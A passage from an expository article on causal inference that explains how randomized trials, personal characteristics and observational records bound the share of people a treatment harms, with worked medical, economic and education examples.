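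Suppose 60% of people would reach some cutoff under the alternative and only 45% would reach it under the treatment. Then at least 15% of people would reach the cutoff only under the alternative, so the treatment harms them. The cutoff with the largest such gap gives the best lower bound on the share of people harmed.

For the upper bound on harm, we look for people the treatment cannot have harmed, such as those who would do at least as well as the cutoff with the treatment and no better than it without. If 70% of people meet the first condition and 60% meet the second, at least 30% meet both, so harm is at most 70%. The cutoff with the largest guaranteed overlap gives the best upper bound.

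A theorem by Kallus puts both steps into one expression. For people with the same recorded characteristics, or for a whole trial that recorded none, let

$$D(y) = P\big(Y(1) < y\big) - P\big(Y(0) \le y\big).$$

Then

$$\sup_y D(y) \ \le\ P(H) \ \le\ 1 + \inf_y D(y),$$

where $\sup$ and $\inf$ are the highest and lowest values that $D$ reaches or approaches as $y$ runs over all numbers, including those between possible outcomes. In the drug trial, with death scored 0 and survival 1, $D$ is $-0.79$ at $y=0$, $-0.28$ between 0 and 1, $-0.49$ at $y=1$, and zero everywhere else. The highest value is 0 and the lowest is $-0.79$, so $P(H)$ lies between 0 and 0.21, as before.

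Statisticians call these Makarov bounds. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) traces them to Andrey Kolmogorov, who asked what we can say about the sum of two random quantities if we know the distribution of each but not how they are related. Makarov and Rüschendorf answered the question independently in 1982. The effect of a treatment on one person is a difference between two such quantities, so the same mathematics applies.

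The difference between $<$ and $\le$ in $D(y)$ matters when outcomes are discrete. A common simpler formula uses $\le$ in both places, which is fine for continuous outcomes, where exact ties between the two distributions do not affect the bounds. Yan and colleagues use the simpler formula and note in a footnote that discrete outcomes may need a correction. Without the correction, the formula gives an upper bound on harm of 72% in the drug trial. This is far too high, because only 21% of men survive without the drug, so it can kill at most 21%. The 72% is the largest possible share of men who do not benefit, because the formula counts every man who would have the same outcome either way as harmed.

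Zhang and Richardson found a related mistake in widely used formulas. In their example, 70% of treated people end up at the lowest of three levels, and 50% of untreated people end up at the highest. The treatment must therefore move at least 20% of people from the highest level to the lowest, but the older formula gives a lower bound of zero.

### A stroke trial, and how wide the bounds can get

*Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (Mandel and Rodan, 2026) applies the bounds to a trial that randomly assigned 500 stroke patients to usual care, either alone or with a treatment delivered through an artery. After 90 days, doctors scored each patient's disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead).

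| Score after 90 days | With treatment | Usual care only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or better | 11.6% | 6.0% | 5.6 points |
| 2 or better | 32.6% | 19.1% | 13.5 points |
| 3 or better | 51.1% | 35.6% | 15.5 points |
| 4 or better | 73.4% | 65.9% | 7.5 points |
| 5 or better (alive) | 79.0% | 77.9% | 1.1 points |

The largest difference is 15.5 points, so the treatment helps at least 15.5% of patients. It helps at most 79%, because the 21% who die with the treatment cannot have benefited from it. The upper bound on harm comes from a score of 4. With the treatment, 73.4% of patients do at least that well, and with usual care 64.4% do no better than that. At least 37.8% of patients fit both descriptions and so are not harmed, which means the treatment harms at most 62.2%. These bounds do not account for sampling error, and the 15.5-point difference alone has a margin of error of roughly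 9 points.

If we count only whether a patient reaches a score of 2 or better, harm is at most 19.1%. But this measure leaves out some harms. For example, a patient who would have scored 3 with usual care but dies with the treatment no longer counts as harmed.

Assuming that each patient's two outcomes are unrelated raises the lower bound on benefit, to 48.6% here, but can badly overstate it. Mandel and Rodan show that if a treatment did nothing and patients were spread evenly over three outcome levels, the same calculation would imply that it helped a third of them.

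Bounds for continuous outcomes can be even wider. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with the same spread in both arms, and the treatment raises the mean by half a standard deviation. The Makarov bounds then allow any $P(H)$ from zero to about 80%. The mean can rise even when about four in five people are harmed, because their losses can be small compared with the gains of the rest.

Outcomes measured on a scale can reveal harm behind a positive average. Suppose everyone scores 5 under the alternative, while under the treatment 80% score 8 and 20% score 2. The treatment raises the mean by 1.8 points but harms exactly 20% of people, and the trial identifies that share.

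### What the trial has to get right

These bounds all assume that the trial's results are correct for the people the decision will affect. Random assignment makes the two arms comparable, but this assumption can still fail in several ways.

First, Mueller and Pearl assume that everyone takes the action they are assigned. If some people in the treated arm skip the drug, or some in the other arm obtain it, the trial measures the effect of offering the drug. Trials of AI are especially prone to this problem because anyone in the arm without AI can open a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring participants' use of AI, which would reveal the problem, and randomizing whole groups rather than individuals. *Treatment Effects on Ordinal Outcomes* (2015) extends the bounds to trials in which some people do not comply.

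Interference between people is harder to spot. *Negative Spillover* (2023) warns that treating some patients in a trial can make things worse for others, and lists a scarce resource as one of the conditions for this. For example, if an AI tool moves its patients up the queue for a scanner, patients in the arm without the tool wait longer and do worse than they would if the tool did not exist. Suppose 21% of that arm survive, but 30% would have survived without the delays. The trial then puts the ceiling on $P(H)$ at 21% instead of 30%, which makes the tool look safer than it is.

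Experimenters can detect interference by varying the proportion of people treated across sites. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes two-level designs that compare effects under different treatment proportions. If untreated people do worse at sites that treat more people, people at the same site are affecting each other.

Interference can also occur when a professional sees people from both arms. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) checked for this in a trial of a healthcare chatbot. Among patients without access to the chatbot, it compared those whose physicians also saw patients with access to those whose physicians did not. Physicians who saw chatbot users did not appear to treat their other patients differently. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* tested whether a judge's decisions depended on having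 received risk scores in earlier cases. Across 1,891 cases, it found no significant sign of this ($p$-value 0.71), although the data did not record the order of cases within a day.

The sample must also represent the population of interest. Dawid and Senn point out that a trial's entry criteria exclude some people but do not make the participants typical. They cite the TARGET study, in which some centers compared the arthritis drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed in important ways from the start, and outcomes differed between the parts even among patients on lumiracoxib.

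Dawid and Senn think the sign of an average effect may still hold for other patients. The sign is much less useful for bounding harm, because the bounds depend on the success rates with and without treatment. If survival in another population were 64% with the drug and 36% without it, the average effect would still be 28 points, but $P(H)$ could be as high as 36%.

Records of ordinary practice can reveal some of these failures. Suppose they show that 25% of a population went without the drug and survived. At least 25% would then survive if nobody took it, so a trial with 21% survival in the untreated arm cannot be right for that population. If sampling error and biased records do not explain the mismatch, the trial's patients may be unrepresentative, or taking part in a trial may itself change patients' outcomes. Dawid and Senn give the general rule: for each action and outcome, the share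 of people in the records who had both cannot exceed the share of trial patients assigned that action who had that outcome. A trial can satisfy this rule and still be unrepresentative, because the rule detects only mismatches large enough to make the trial and the records contradict each other.

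## Narrowing the bounds with personal characteristics, and estimating them

In Mueller and Pearl's invented trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% survive without it, so the drug could harm anywhere from 0% to 21% of them. Besides survival, real trials usually record age, diagnosis, test results and other characteristics from before the treatment, and these can narrow the range, sometimes by a lot.

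### Bounds for each group, then an average

The idea is to apply the trial-only bounds separately to each group of people with the same characteristics, and then average over the groups. Let $\mu(X,a)$ be the chance of a good outcome for people with characteristics $X$ under action $a$. In a trial, this is the success rate among people with those characteristics who got that action. Kallus proves that the sharp bounds are

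$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{\mu(X,0)-\mu(X,1),\ 0\}\big] \ \le\ P(H) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\mu(X,0),\ 1-\mu(X,1)\}\big].$$

Each group that does worse on average with the treatment adds the drop in its success rate to the lower bound, and every other group adds zero. For the upper bound, each group adds either the share who would do well without the treatment or the share who would do badly with it, whichever is smaller.

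Suppose half of the patients carry a certain gene variant. Here are two populations that would both produce the 49% and 21% survival rates.

| | Survive without the drug | Survive with the drug | $P(H)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Population 1** | | | |
| Non-carriers | 2% | 88% | 0% to 2% |
| Carriers | 40% | 10% | 30% to 40% |
| Everyone | 21% | 49% | **15% to 21%** |
| **Population 2** | | | |
| Non-carriers | 2% | 8% | 0% to 2% |
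| Carriers | 40% | 90% | 0% to 10% |
| Everyone | 21% | 49% | **0% to 6%** |

We could not tell these populations apart using a trial that did not record the variant. With the variant recorded, we know that the drug harms at least 15% of patients in population 1 and at most 6% in population 2.

The narrower bounds are useful even for a patient who has never had a gene test. Dawid and Senn point out that the group results don't change the average effect for her, since her chances of survival are still 49% and 21% if we don't know whether she is a carrier. But in population 1, these results raise the lower bound on her probability of harm from zero to 15%.

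The same method works for switching from one policy to another. Only people whose action changes contribute to the bounds. For those who would lose the treatment, we swap the two actions in the formula.

### When characteristics help

In population 1, the variant raised the lower bound but left the upper bound at 21%. In population 2, it lowered the upper bound but left the lower bound at zero. This is because, as Dawid and Senn show, the lower bound rises only if the treatment improves the success rate in some groups and worsens it in others. The upper bound falls only if the two success rates add up to more than 100% in some groups and less than 100% in others.

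The 100% mark determines which limit applies. Below it, fewer people would do well without the treatment than would do badly with it, so the share who would do well without it is the upper limit on harm. Above it, the upper limit is the share who would do badly with the treatment. If the same limit applies in every group, averaging over the groups gives the same bound as the trial alone.

So a characteristic can predict outcomes well without narrowing the bounds. Suppose the drug raises survival from 10% to 40% among non-carriers and from 32% to 58% among carriers. Carriers survive much more often with or without the drug, but the drug helps both groups on average, and in each group the survival rates with and without it add up to less than 100%. The bounds on $P(H)$ therefore stay at 0% and 21%.

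### When the bounds meet

The best prediction of a person's outcome under action $a$ is whichever outcome is more common among people with the same characteristics. It is wrong with probability $w_a(X)$, the smaller of $\mu(X,a)$ and $1-\mu(X,a)$. Subtracting the lower bound on $P(H)$ from the upper bound gives the width of the interval:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{w_0(X),\ w_1(X)\}\big].$$

To find the width of the interval, we take the action whose outcome is easier to predict in each group, find the chance that the best prediction of that outcome is wrong, and average these chances over the groups. In both populations, this chance is 2% for non-carriers and 10% for carriers, so both intervals are 6 points wide.

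This formula explains Kallus's theorem on when the data identify $P(H)$, which happens when the width is zero. The width is zero if and only if, for practically everyone, $X$ predicts the outcome of at least one action with certainty. For a switch between two policies, this only has to hold for people whose action changes. The action with the certain outcome can differ between groups, so one group might always die untreated while another always recovers with treatment.

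In practice, personal characteristics almost never predict outcomes this well. If we can't predict anyone's outcome with more than 90% certainty under either action, the interval is at least 10 percentage points wide, no matter how many characteristics we record or how many people we enroll.

Narrowing the interval further requires an assumption about how a person's two outcomes go together. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) does this by limiting the correlation, $r$, between them. If $p$ and $q$ are the success rates with and without the treatment, then

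$$P(H) = q(1-p) - r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

In the 49% and 21% trial, a correlation $r$ between 0 and 0.3 would put $P(H)$ between 4.6% and 10.7%. The lower bound is then above zero even though the average effect is positive, which the paper calls paradoxical. No trial can measure $r$, so the paper also proposes a sensitivity analysis that shows how the result changes with $r$.

### Why plugging in a fitted model misleads

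With two groups, we can count the survivors in each. With age, income and thirty test results, nearly every patient has a unique combination of values, so we need a statistical or machine-learning model to predict $\mu(X,0)$ and $\mu(X,1)$. The obvious next step is to plug the predictions into the formulas for the bounds and average over everyone.

Kallus warns against this because the model's errors carry over directly into the bounds. If the model is systematically wrong, we may not know in which direction the bounds are off.

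Even random errors can bias the bounds, because they do not cancel out. Suppose a drug affects nobody, but the model predicts an effect of +6 percentage points for half of the patients and −6 for the other half. The errors average to zero, but the formula for the lower bound counts only the negative effects, so it gives a lower bound on $P(H)$ of 3% instead of zero. Random errors also tend to pull the upper bound down, because its formula takes the smaller of two numbers. The estimated interval can therefore be too narrow.

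Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, show how severe this problem can be. They simulated 1,000 trials of 500 people each, with a treatment that harmed 19.7% of the population. They plugged in predictions from a nearest-neighbors model, which predicts a person's outcome from the most similar people in the data. The resulting interval averaged 3.0% to 12.4% and contained the true value in only about one trial in a thousand.

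### Sorting with the model, counting with real outcomes

Kallus's solution is to use the model mainly to sort people and to let their actual outcomes determine the size of the bounds. The procedure is:

1. Split the data at random into several parts, such as five.
2. Set one part aside and fit the models to the rest.
3. Use the models to sort the people in the part set aside. For the lower bound, we ask whether the treatment lowers a person's predicted chance of a good outcome. For the upper bound, we ask whether their two predicted chances add up to less than 100%.
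4. Give each of these people a score based on their actual outcome.
5. Repeat this for every part, and average all the scores.

The score starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with what happened. Let $A$ be 1 for people who got the treatment and 0 for the rest, let $Y$ be the outcome, and let $e(X)$ be the chance of getting the treatment, which is known in a trial. Then

$$\Gamma_1 = \hat\mu(X,1) + \frac{A}{e(X)}\big(Y-\hat\mu(X,1)\big), \qquad \Gamma_0 = \hat\mu(X,0) + \frac{1-A}{1-e(X)}\big(Y-\hat\mu(X,0)\big),$$

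where the hats mark predictions. A person's score for the lower bound is $\Gamma_0-\Gamma_1$ if the predicted effect is negative, and zero otherwise. Their score for the upper bound is $\Gamma_0$ if the predicted chances add up to less than 100%, and $1-\Gamma_1$ otherwise.

As an example of the correction, suppose half of the patients in a trial get the drug. For one kind of patient, the model predicts 40% survival without the drug and 30% with it. The first prediction is right, but only 20% survive with the drug. Using the predictions alone would give a drop of 10 percentage points, when the real drop is 20.

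| | Score if the patient survives | Score if the patient dies | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug (20% survive) | −1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Without the drug (40% survive) | 1.3 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Both arms** | | | **0.2** |

The average score is 0.2, which is the real drop. The individual scores are not probabilities and mean nothing on their own.

Cross-fitting means fitting the model on one part of the data and scoring people in another. Without it, a flexible model would pick out patients who happened to do badly on the drug, and we would then count the same bad luck as evidence of harm. The people being scored had no influence on the model, so their luck does not affect how it sorts them.

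Because each bound is now an average of scores, its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of people. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the bound. Kallus proves that these intervals are correct in large samples if the models improve with more data, even fairly slowly, and if not too many people are close to the line between one sort and the other. Sorting mistakes near that line barely change the lower bound, because the treatment has little effect on the groups there.

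### A bad model gives wider bounds, not false ones

In a trial, the bounds remain valid even if the model sorts people badly, as long as we measure success rates on people whose data we didn't use to choose the groups. If a group's success rate is lower with the treatment than without it, the treatment must harm at least enough of its members to account for the drop, no matter how we chose the group.

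In population 1, a perfect model picks out all the carriers and gives a lower bound of 15% on the share of patients the drug harms. A model that picks out only half of the carriers gives 7.5%. One that picks out all the carriers and half of the non-carriers gives −6.5%, which is valid but uninformative. The upper bound also stays valid when the model errs, because the formula uses the smaller of two numbers and choosing the wrong one can only raise the bound. If the model makes this mistake for the non-carriers, it uses 12% instead of 2%, and the upper bound rises from 21% to 26%.

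Kallus calls this property "double validity". Records of ordinary practice require more assumptions, because the chance of getting the treatment is not known in advance. Unconfoundedness has to hold, and the analyst has to correctly model either who gets treated or the outcomes.

### A simulation and a job-counseling experiment

Kallus tested the method on simulated people with seven characteristics and one setting that controls how well these predict outcomes. When the characteristics predict nothing, every outcome is a coin toss. When they predict perfectly, the population splits into four equal response types, so the treatment harms exactly 25%. These are the sharp bounds that follow from Kallus's formulas at different levels of predictability:

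| Chance of predicting an outcome correctly | Lower bound on $P(H)$ | Upper bound on $P(H)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 20% | 30% |
| 100% | 25% | 25% |

The simulation has a true value of $P(H)$ only in the last row. Kallus specified only the chance of a good outcome under each action, and any value between the bounds fits those chances.

The real data came from a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, counseling from a public agency, or counseling from private firms. The outcome was whether they found a job within six months. Kallus considered a switch from private to public counseling. The average effect was slightly positive, so a policymaker might well make the switch, especially if it also saved money.

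Without personal characteristics, the lower bound on harm was zero. The characteristics in the data did not predict employment very well, but using them raised both the lower bound and the bottom of its confidence interval above zero. The same happened for switches from standard benefits to either kind of counseling. In each case, some people who would have found work under the old program would not find it under the new one. Kallus used simple linear regressions to estimate these bounds, relying on the guarantee that a poor fit would only loosen them.

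A lower bound just above zero shows only that the switch harms somebody. The upper bounds remained far higher, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the harm is rare or common.

### Four groups are enough

Liang and Wu found a simpler way to reach the same bounds. They prove that nobody needs thousands of small groups, because the right four always give the sharp bounds. We put each person in a group according to which of these statements we can make with the most confidence:

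- They will do well with the treatment.
- They will do badly with the treatment.
- They will do well without the treatment.
- They will do badly without the treatment.

We then count the successes in each arm of each group, apply the trial-only bounds, and average the results, weighting by group size. Combining people this way doesn't widen the bounds, because the same limits apply to everyone in a group. In population 1, for example, non-carriers go into the last group because 98% of them die without the drug, and carriers go into the second because 90% of them die with it.

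In practice, a model has to predict which group each person belongs to. Liang and Wu fit the model to one half of the data, use it to sort the other half, and then swap the halves. As with Kallus's method, bad sorting widens the bounds, but they remain valid. Splitting the groups further never loosens the sharp bounds, although very small groups make the estimates noisy.

These are the results for the simulated treatment that harmed 19.7% of people. The last column shows how far the true value was outside the interval on average, counting values inside it as zero.

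| Method | Average interval for $P(H)$ | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 0% to 20.6% | 0.6 points |
| Nearest neighbors, plugged in | 3.0% to 12.4% | 7.2 points |
| Nearest neighbors, four groups | 7.3% to 20.4% | 0.6 points |
| Random forest, plugged in | 7.6% to 20.5% | 0.5 points |
| Random forest, four groups | 16.7% to 20.4% | 0.7 points |

With a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, the four-group method gave an interval less than a third as wide as the one from plugging in, with little loss of accuracy. Where the interval narrowly missed the true value, the cause was mostly sampling error, because the true value is very close to the upper bound. Adding a confidence interval accounts for this error. Liang and Wu's confidence intervals are conservative, and those with a nominal level of 75% contained the true value about 98% of the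 time.

Plugging in the random forest did much worse than using four groups when the treatment harmed almost nobody. With a true value of 0.1%, the plug-in interval ran from 0.8% to 15.2% on average and contained the true value in only 0.5% of trials. The four-group interval ran from 0.1% to 5.3% and contained the true value in 76.5% of trials.

Liang and Wu also reanalyzed ACTG 175, an HIV trial that compared a combination of two drugs with one of them alone. They counted an outcome as good if a patient's CD4 cells, which the virus destroys, had increased after about 20 weeks. The combination raised the share of good outcomes by 11.9 percentage points. Without using patients' characteristics, they could conclude only that it harmed at most 43.6% of patients. Using characteristics and a random forest, they estimated that the share harmed was between 0.4% and 31.8%. After allowing for sampling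 error, the lower bound was zero, so they found no evidence that the combination harmed anyone.

The upper bound of nearly a third is the largest share of patients the combination could be harming, given the data, not evidence that it harms that many. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026), which derives bounds on harm for models of how patients' conditions change, makes the same point about its own upper bounds.

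### Incomes and other outcomes on a scale

The estimators described so far need outcomes that are either good or bad. In *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects*, Fava (2024) uses the characteristics for a different kind of adjustment that handles outcomes such as income.

Suppose 100 households would earn \$1,000, \$2,000 and so on, up to \$100,000, without a loan, and the loan lowers each household's income by \$1,000. The loan harms every household, but the distribution of incomes hardly changes. At any cutoff, at most 1% more of the households fall below it with the loan than without it, so the lower bound on harm from the trial alone is 1%. Suppose we can also predict exactly what each household would earn without the loan. If we subtract that prediction from the household's actual income, every household without a loan is at zero and every household with one is at −\$1,000.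 The two distributions no longer overlap, and the lower bound rises to 100%.

This is legitimate because subtracting the same number from both of a household's potential outcomes does not change the difference between them. The number can be anything that depends only on characteristics from before the treatment. A poor choice widens the bounds, but they remain valid. Fava proves that, among households with the same characteristics, the best choice for the lower bound is the income level at which the distributions with and without the treatment are furthest apart. The upper bound generally needs a different choice.

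Fava applied this to five microcredit trials, in which lenders offered small loans at random. In the Egyptian trial, they offered some borrowers loans twice as large as others. None of the trials had found a statistically significant average effect on household income.

| Trial | Households | Harmed at least: without characteristics | Harmed at least: with characteristics | Harmed at most: without characteristics | Harmed at most: with characteristics |
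|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 2009 | 995 | 4.0% | 10.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Egypt, 2016 | 955 | 0.9% | 26.0% | 96.6% | 78.7% |
| Philippines, 2006 | 1,113 | 7.1% | 8.3% | 93.1% | 97.1% |
| Philippines, 2010 | 1,964 | 2.2% | 14.5% | 95.1% | 73.9% |
| South Africa, 2004 | 548 | 3.3% | 2.8% | 91.3% | 87.6% |

In Egypt, the average effect was a statistically insignificant gain of \$1,224 a year, but the larger loan would have lowered income for at least 26% of households and raised it for at least 21.3%. These percentages assume that no household would have the same income either way.

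Using personal characteristics did not always narrow the bounds. The upper bound rose in the 2006 Philippine trial, and the lower bound fell slightly in South Africa. This can happen when the predictions are poor or the sample is small. Fava notes that one can calculate the bounds with and without characteristics and use the tighter ones.

All five lower bounds were significantly above zero at the 10% level, and four at the 5% level. These tests use cross-fitting and rely on approximations that hold in large samples. Fava also offers a confidence interval that is valid for any sample size and any model the analyst uses, but it ran from 0% to 100% in all five trials. Getting a useful interval with this guarantee would take much larger trials.

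The bounds also count a household that loses \$10 the same as one that loses \$10,000. Fava points out that the losses may be small and a normal result of risky investments, so taking the loan could still be a sensible gamble.

### Why nobody can name the people harmed

Even when the lower bound proves that a treatment harms some people, the data cannot show who they are. Kallus explains that this is because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person, which is also why $P(H)$ is not identified.

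At best, we can point to a group. In population 1 the obvious group is the carriers, whose survival rate falls from 40% to 10% with the drug. But the drug harms only 30% to 40% of carriers. Another 50% to 60% would die either way, and the drug may save up to 10%. A list of all the carriers would therefore consist mostly of people the drug does not harm. It would also leave out any non-carriers the drug harms, who could be up to 2% of non-carriers. In population 2, no group does worse on average with the drug, so we would have no group to point to even if the drug harmed 6% of patients.

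*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) studies the people with the worst predicted effects, such as the bottom 10%. The 10% of individuals who are actually worst affected must fare at least as badly, on average, as this group. An analyst can also describe the group, for example by checking how many of its members belong to a minority, and use the description to design a better treatment. In the French experiment, Kallus found that a small average gain came with losses for a substantial part of the population.

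This approach can be unfair if the recorded characteristics predict effects well for some people and poorly for others, because averaging will hide more of the harm to people whose effects are poorly predicted. If the concern is about a particular group, such as a racial minority, Kallus suggests including membership of that group, or something closely related to it, among the characteristics, but this doesn't help groups that nobody has thought of.

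## Adding records of ordinary decisions and assumptions about how people respond

A trial assigns the treatment at random, which makes its two arms comparable but means the trial doesn't show what people would have chosen for themselves. Outside a trial, a patient may take or avoid a drug because of symptoms, family history or a doctor's hunch, and any of these may be related to how the drug would affect them. Mueller and Pearl therefore combine the trial with records of what people did when free to choose. In these records, the people who take a drug differ from those who avoid it. This difference is useful for bounding harm, although it is also why analysts usually distrust such records.

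In the earlier drug trial, 10% of patients die in each arm, so the trial doesn't show whether the drug affects anyone's survival. If a survey of patients who could choose whether to take the drug finds that all of them survived, then the 10% who would die with the drug must have avoided it, and taking it would have killed them. The 10% who would die without the drug must have taken it, so it saved them. $P(B)$ and $P(H)$ are therefore both exactly 10%.

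Suppose instead that everyone who took the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived. The drug saved none of the takers, because they died, and it could not have saved the others, because they survived without it, so $P(B)$ is zero. The average effect, $P(B) - P(H)$, is also zero, so $P(H)$ must be zero too. The takers must therefore be the 10% of patients who die either way.

### Using choice as a personal characteristic

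The same reasoning works with less extreme records. Watson and Beckers take the trial with 49% survival with the drug and 21% without it, and add these invented records from the same population:

| Share of all patients | Survived | Died | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 28% | 42% | 70% |
| Went without it | 14% | 16% | 30% |

According to the trial, 21% of all patients would survive without the drug. The records show that 14% of patients went without it and survived, so the other 7% must be people who took the drug but would have survived without it, or a tenth of the takers. Similarly, the trial shows that 49% of patients would survive with the drug. The records show that 28% took it and survived, so the other 21% must be people who didn't take the drug but would have survived with it, or seven tenths of the non-takers.

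We now know the survival rates with and without treatment for both takers and non-takers, even though the trial didn't record what participants would have chosen. We can apply the trial-only bounds to each group and average the results, just as we would with a gene variant.

| | Survive without the drug | Survive with the drug | $P(H)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takers (70%) | 10% | 40% | 0% to 10% |
| Non-takers (30%) | 47% | 70% | 0% to 30% |
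| **Everyone** | 21% | 49% | **0% to 16%** |

The upper bound on $P(H)$ falls from 21% to 16%, and the upper bound on $P(B)$ falls from 49% to 44%. The lower bound on $P(H)$ stays at zero because the drug raises survival on average in both groups.

The records help here because takers and non-takers would respond differently. If patients had chosen by tossing a coin, both groups would have the same survival rates as the whole population, and the upper bound would still be 21%.

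### The Tian–Pearl bounds

Tian and Pearl derived the general formula in 2000. As before, $p$ and $q$ are the trial's success rates with and without the treatment. Let $T_+$ and $T_-$ be the shares of people in the records who took the treatment and had a good or a bad outcome, and let $U_+$ and $U_-$ be the same for people who went without it. The overall success rate in the records is $m = T_+ + U_+$. Then

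$$\max\{0,\ q-p,\ q-m,\ m-p\} \ \le\ P(H) \ \le\ \min\{q,\ \ 1-p,\ \ T_-+U_+,\ \ (q-U_+)+(1-p-T_-)\}.$$

Adding $p-q$ to every term gives sharp bounds on $P(B)$, which equal the average of the separate bounds for takers and non-takers.

Mueller (2025) explains the terms in *Personalized and Situation-Specific Decision Making*. $T_-+U_+$ is a limit because the treatment cannot harm someone who took it and did well, or someone who went without it and did badly. The last term adds the takers who would have done well without the treatment to the non-takers who would have done badly with it. In the example, this is 7% plus 9%.

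For the lower bound, suppose people who choose for themselves do better than they would if everyone got the treatment, so that $m$ exceeds $p$. Then some of them must be doing well because they avoided it. If they do worse than they would if nobody got the treatment, it must be harming some of the people who take it. Records can therefore prove that a treatment harms people even when its average effect is positive.

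Without a trial, the only informative limit left is $T_-+U_+$, which is 56% in the example.

In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) prove a formula for sharp bounds that covers any number of treatments and outcome levels. Analysts can also add any knowledge they have of the causes at work. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) treats the bounds as an optimization problem in which each piece of causal knowledge rules out some populations that fit the data.

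### Men and women with the same trial results

The 49% and 21% survival rates come from Mueller and Pearl's trial, where they are almost the same for both sexes (489 of 1,000 women and 490 of 1,000 men survive with the drug). In a later survey, 70% of each sex had chosen to take the drug. Among people who avoided it, 70% of both sexes survived. Among those who took it, 70% of the men but only 27% of the women survived.

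Subtracting as before gives the survival rates that neither study shows directly.

| | Survive without the drug | Survive with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Women who took it | 0% | 27% |
| Women who avoided it | 70% | 100% |
| Men who took it | 0% | 70% |
| Men who avoided it | 70% | 0% |

No woman who took the drug would have survived without it, and every woman who avoided it would have survived with it. The drug therefore harms no women and would save 27.9% of them. Among men, the drug would save 70% of those who took it (49% of all men) and kill 70% of those who avoided it (21% of all men).

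A doctor who had read only the trial might urge every man to take the drug. If they all did, men's survival would fall from the 70% in the survey to 49%, because every man the drug would kill had avoided it. The same advice, if followed, would raise women's survival from about 40% to 49%.

Mueller and Pearl chose numbers that make the bounds meet, but real records will rarely narrow them to a single value. Dawid and Senn combine the men's trial results with different records, in which 20% of patients took the drug and survived, 50% took it and died, 10% went without it and survived, and 20% went without it and died. $P(H)$ is then between 0% and 12%.

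### The same people and the same treatment

The subtraction is valid only if the trial and the records describe the same population and the same treatment. It also requires consistency, which means that a person who takes the drug by choice would have the same outcome if a trial assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that consistency can fail in medicine, because joining a trial creates fears and expectations that affect how patients respond.

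A mismatch between the records and the trial can be detected if they break Dawid and Senn's rule that no cell of the records may exceed the matching share in the trial. In the women's example, 21% of women in the records went without the drug and survived, exactly the trial's survival rate without it. If the trial had found 19%, a difference well within sampling error for 1,000 women, it would have contradicted the records. If it had found 23%, $P(H)$ could be anything up to 2% instead of exactly zero.

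Mueller applies the bounds to Tennessee's STAR project, an experiment on class size, and counts a high second-grade math score as a good outcome. In the experiment, 79.1% of pupils in small classes had a high score, compared with 74.6% in regular classes. The records come from schools outside the project, where 19% of pupils were in small classes. There, 78% of pupils in small classes and 89% in regular classes had high scores.

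Under the combined bounds, small classes help between 12.6% and 23.5% of pupils. Subtracting the average effect of 4.5 percentage points from each bound gives the share they harm, between 8.1% and 19%. Mueller suggests that Tennessee might have spent more on small classes if it had known that at least one pupil in eight benefited.

The STAR data satisfy Dawid and Senn's rule but have an implausible consequence. Pupils who had small classes in the comparison schools had a high score 78% of the time, and the same subtraction implies that they would have had one only 12% of the time in a regular class. A gain of 66 percentage points is hard to believe when the experiment found an average gain of 4.5. It seems more likely that the comparison schools had stronger pupils. The treatment may have differed too, because Mueller raised the upper limit for a "small" class in those schools from 17 pupils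 to 20. An analyst who combines two sources should calculate these implied success rates and check whether they are believable before relying on the bounds.

If the trial's participants differ from the population in ways that both sources record, the analyst can reweight the trial to match. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (Shahn and Stensrud, 2026) gives two conditions for this. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, trial participants must have the same average outcome under each action as everyone else. Every kind of person in the population must also have had some chance of joining the trial. Reweighting does not help if the trial and the records involve different versions of the treatment.

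### How much a doctor could improve on the trial

Shahn and Stensrud use the same data to ask whether a patient should trust a doctor who departs from the action that did better in a trial. Suppose the treatment did better. A perfect doctor would withhold it from exactly the people it would harm, which would improve on treating everyone by $P(H)$. The upper bound on $P(H)$ therefore limits how much any doctor's judgment could add. In Watson and Beckers's example, treating everyone gives 49% survival and the upper bound is 16 points, so no doctor could raise survival above 65%.

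Shahn and Stensrud separately check whether actual decisions use any relevant information by comparing the success rate in the records with the rate expected if the same number of people had been treated at random. In the example, treating a random 70% of patients would give them a 49% chance of survival and leave the other 30% with a 21% chance, for an overall rate of 40.6%. The actual rate is 42%, so the choices were slightly better than random but worse than treating everyone, which would give a rate of 49%.

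Some individual doctors might nevertheless do better than that. Let $V$ be the average outcome if everyone followed usual care. If no doctor does worse than treating nobody, the share of patient visits that are with doctors who at least match the policy of treating everyone is at most

$$\frac{V-q}{p-q}.$$

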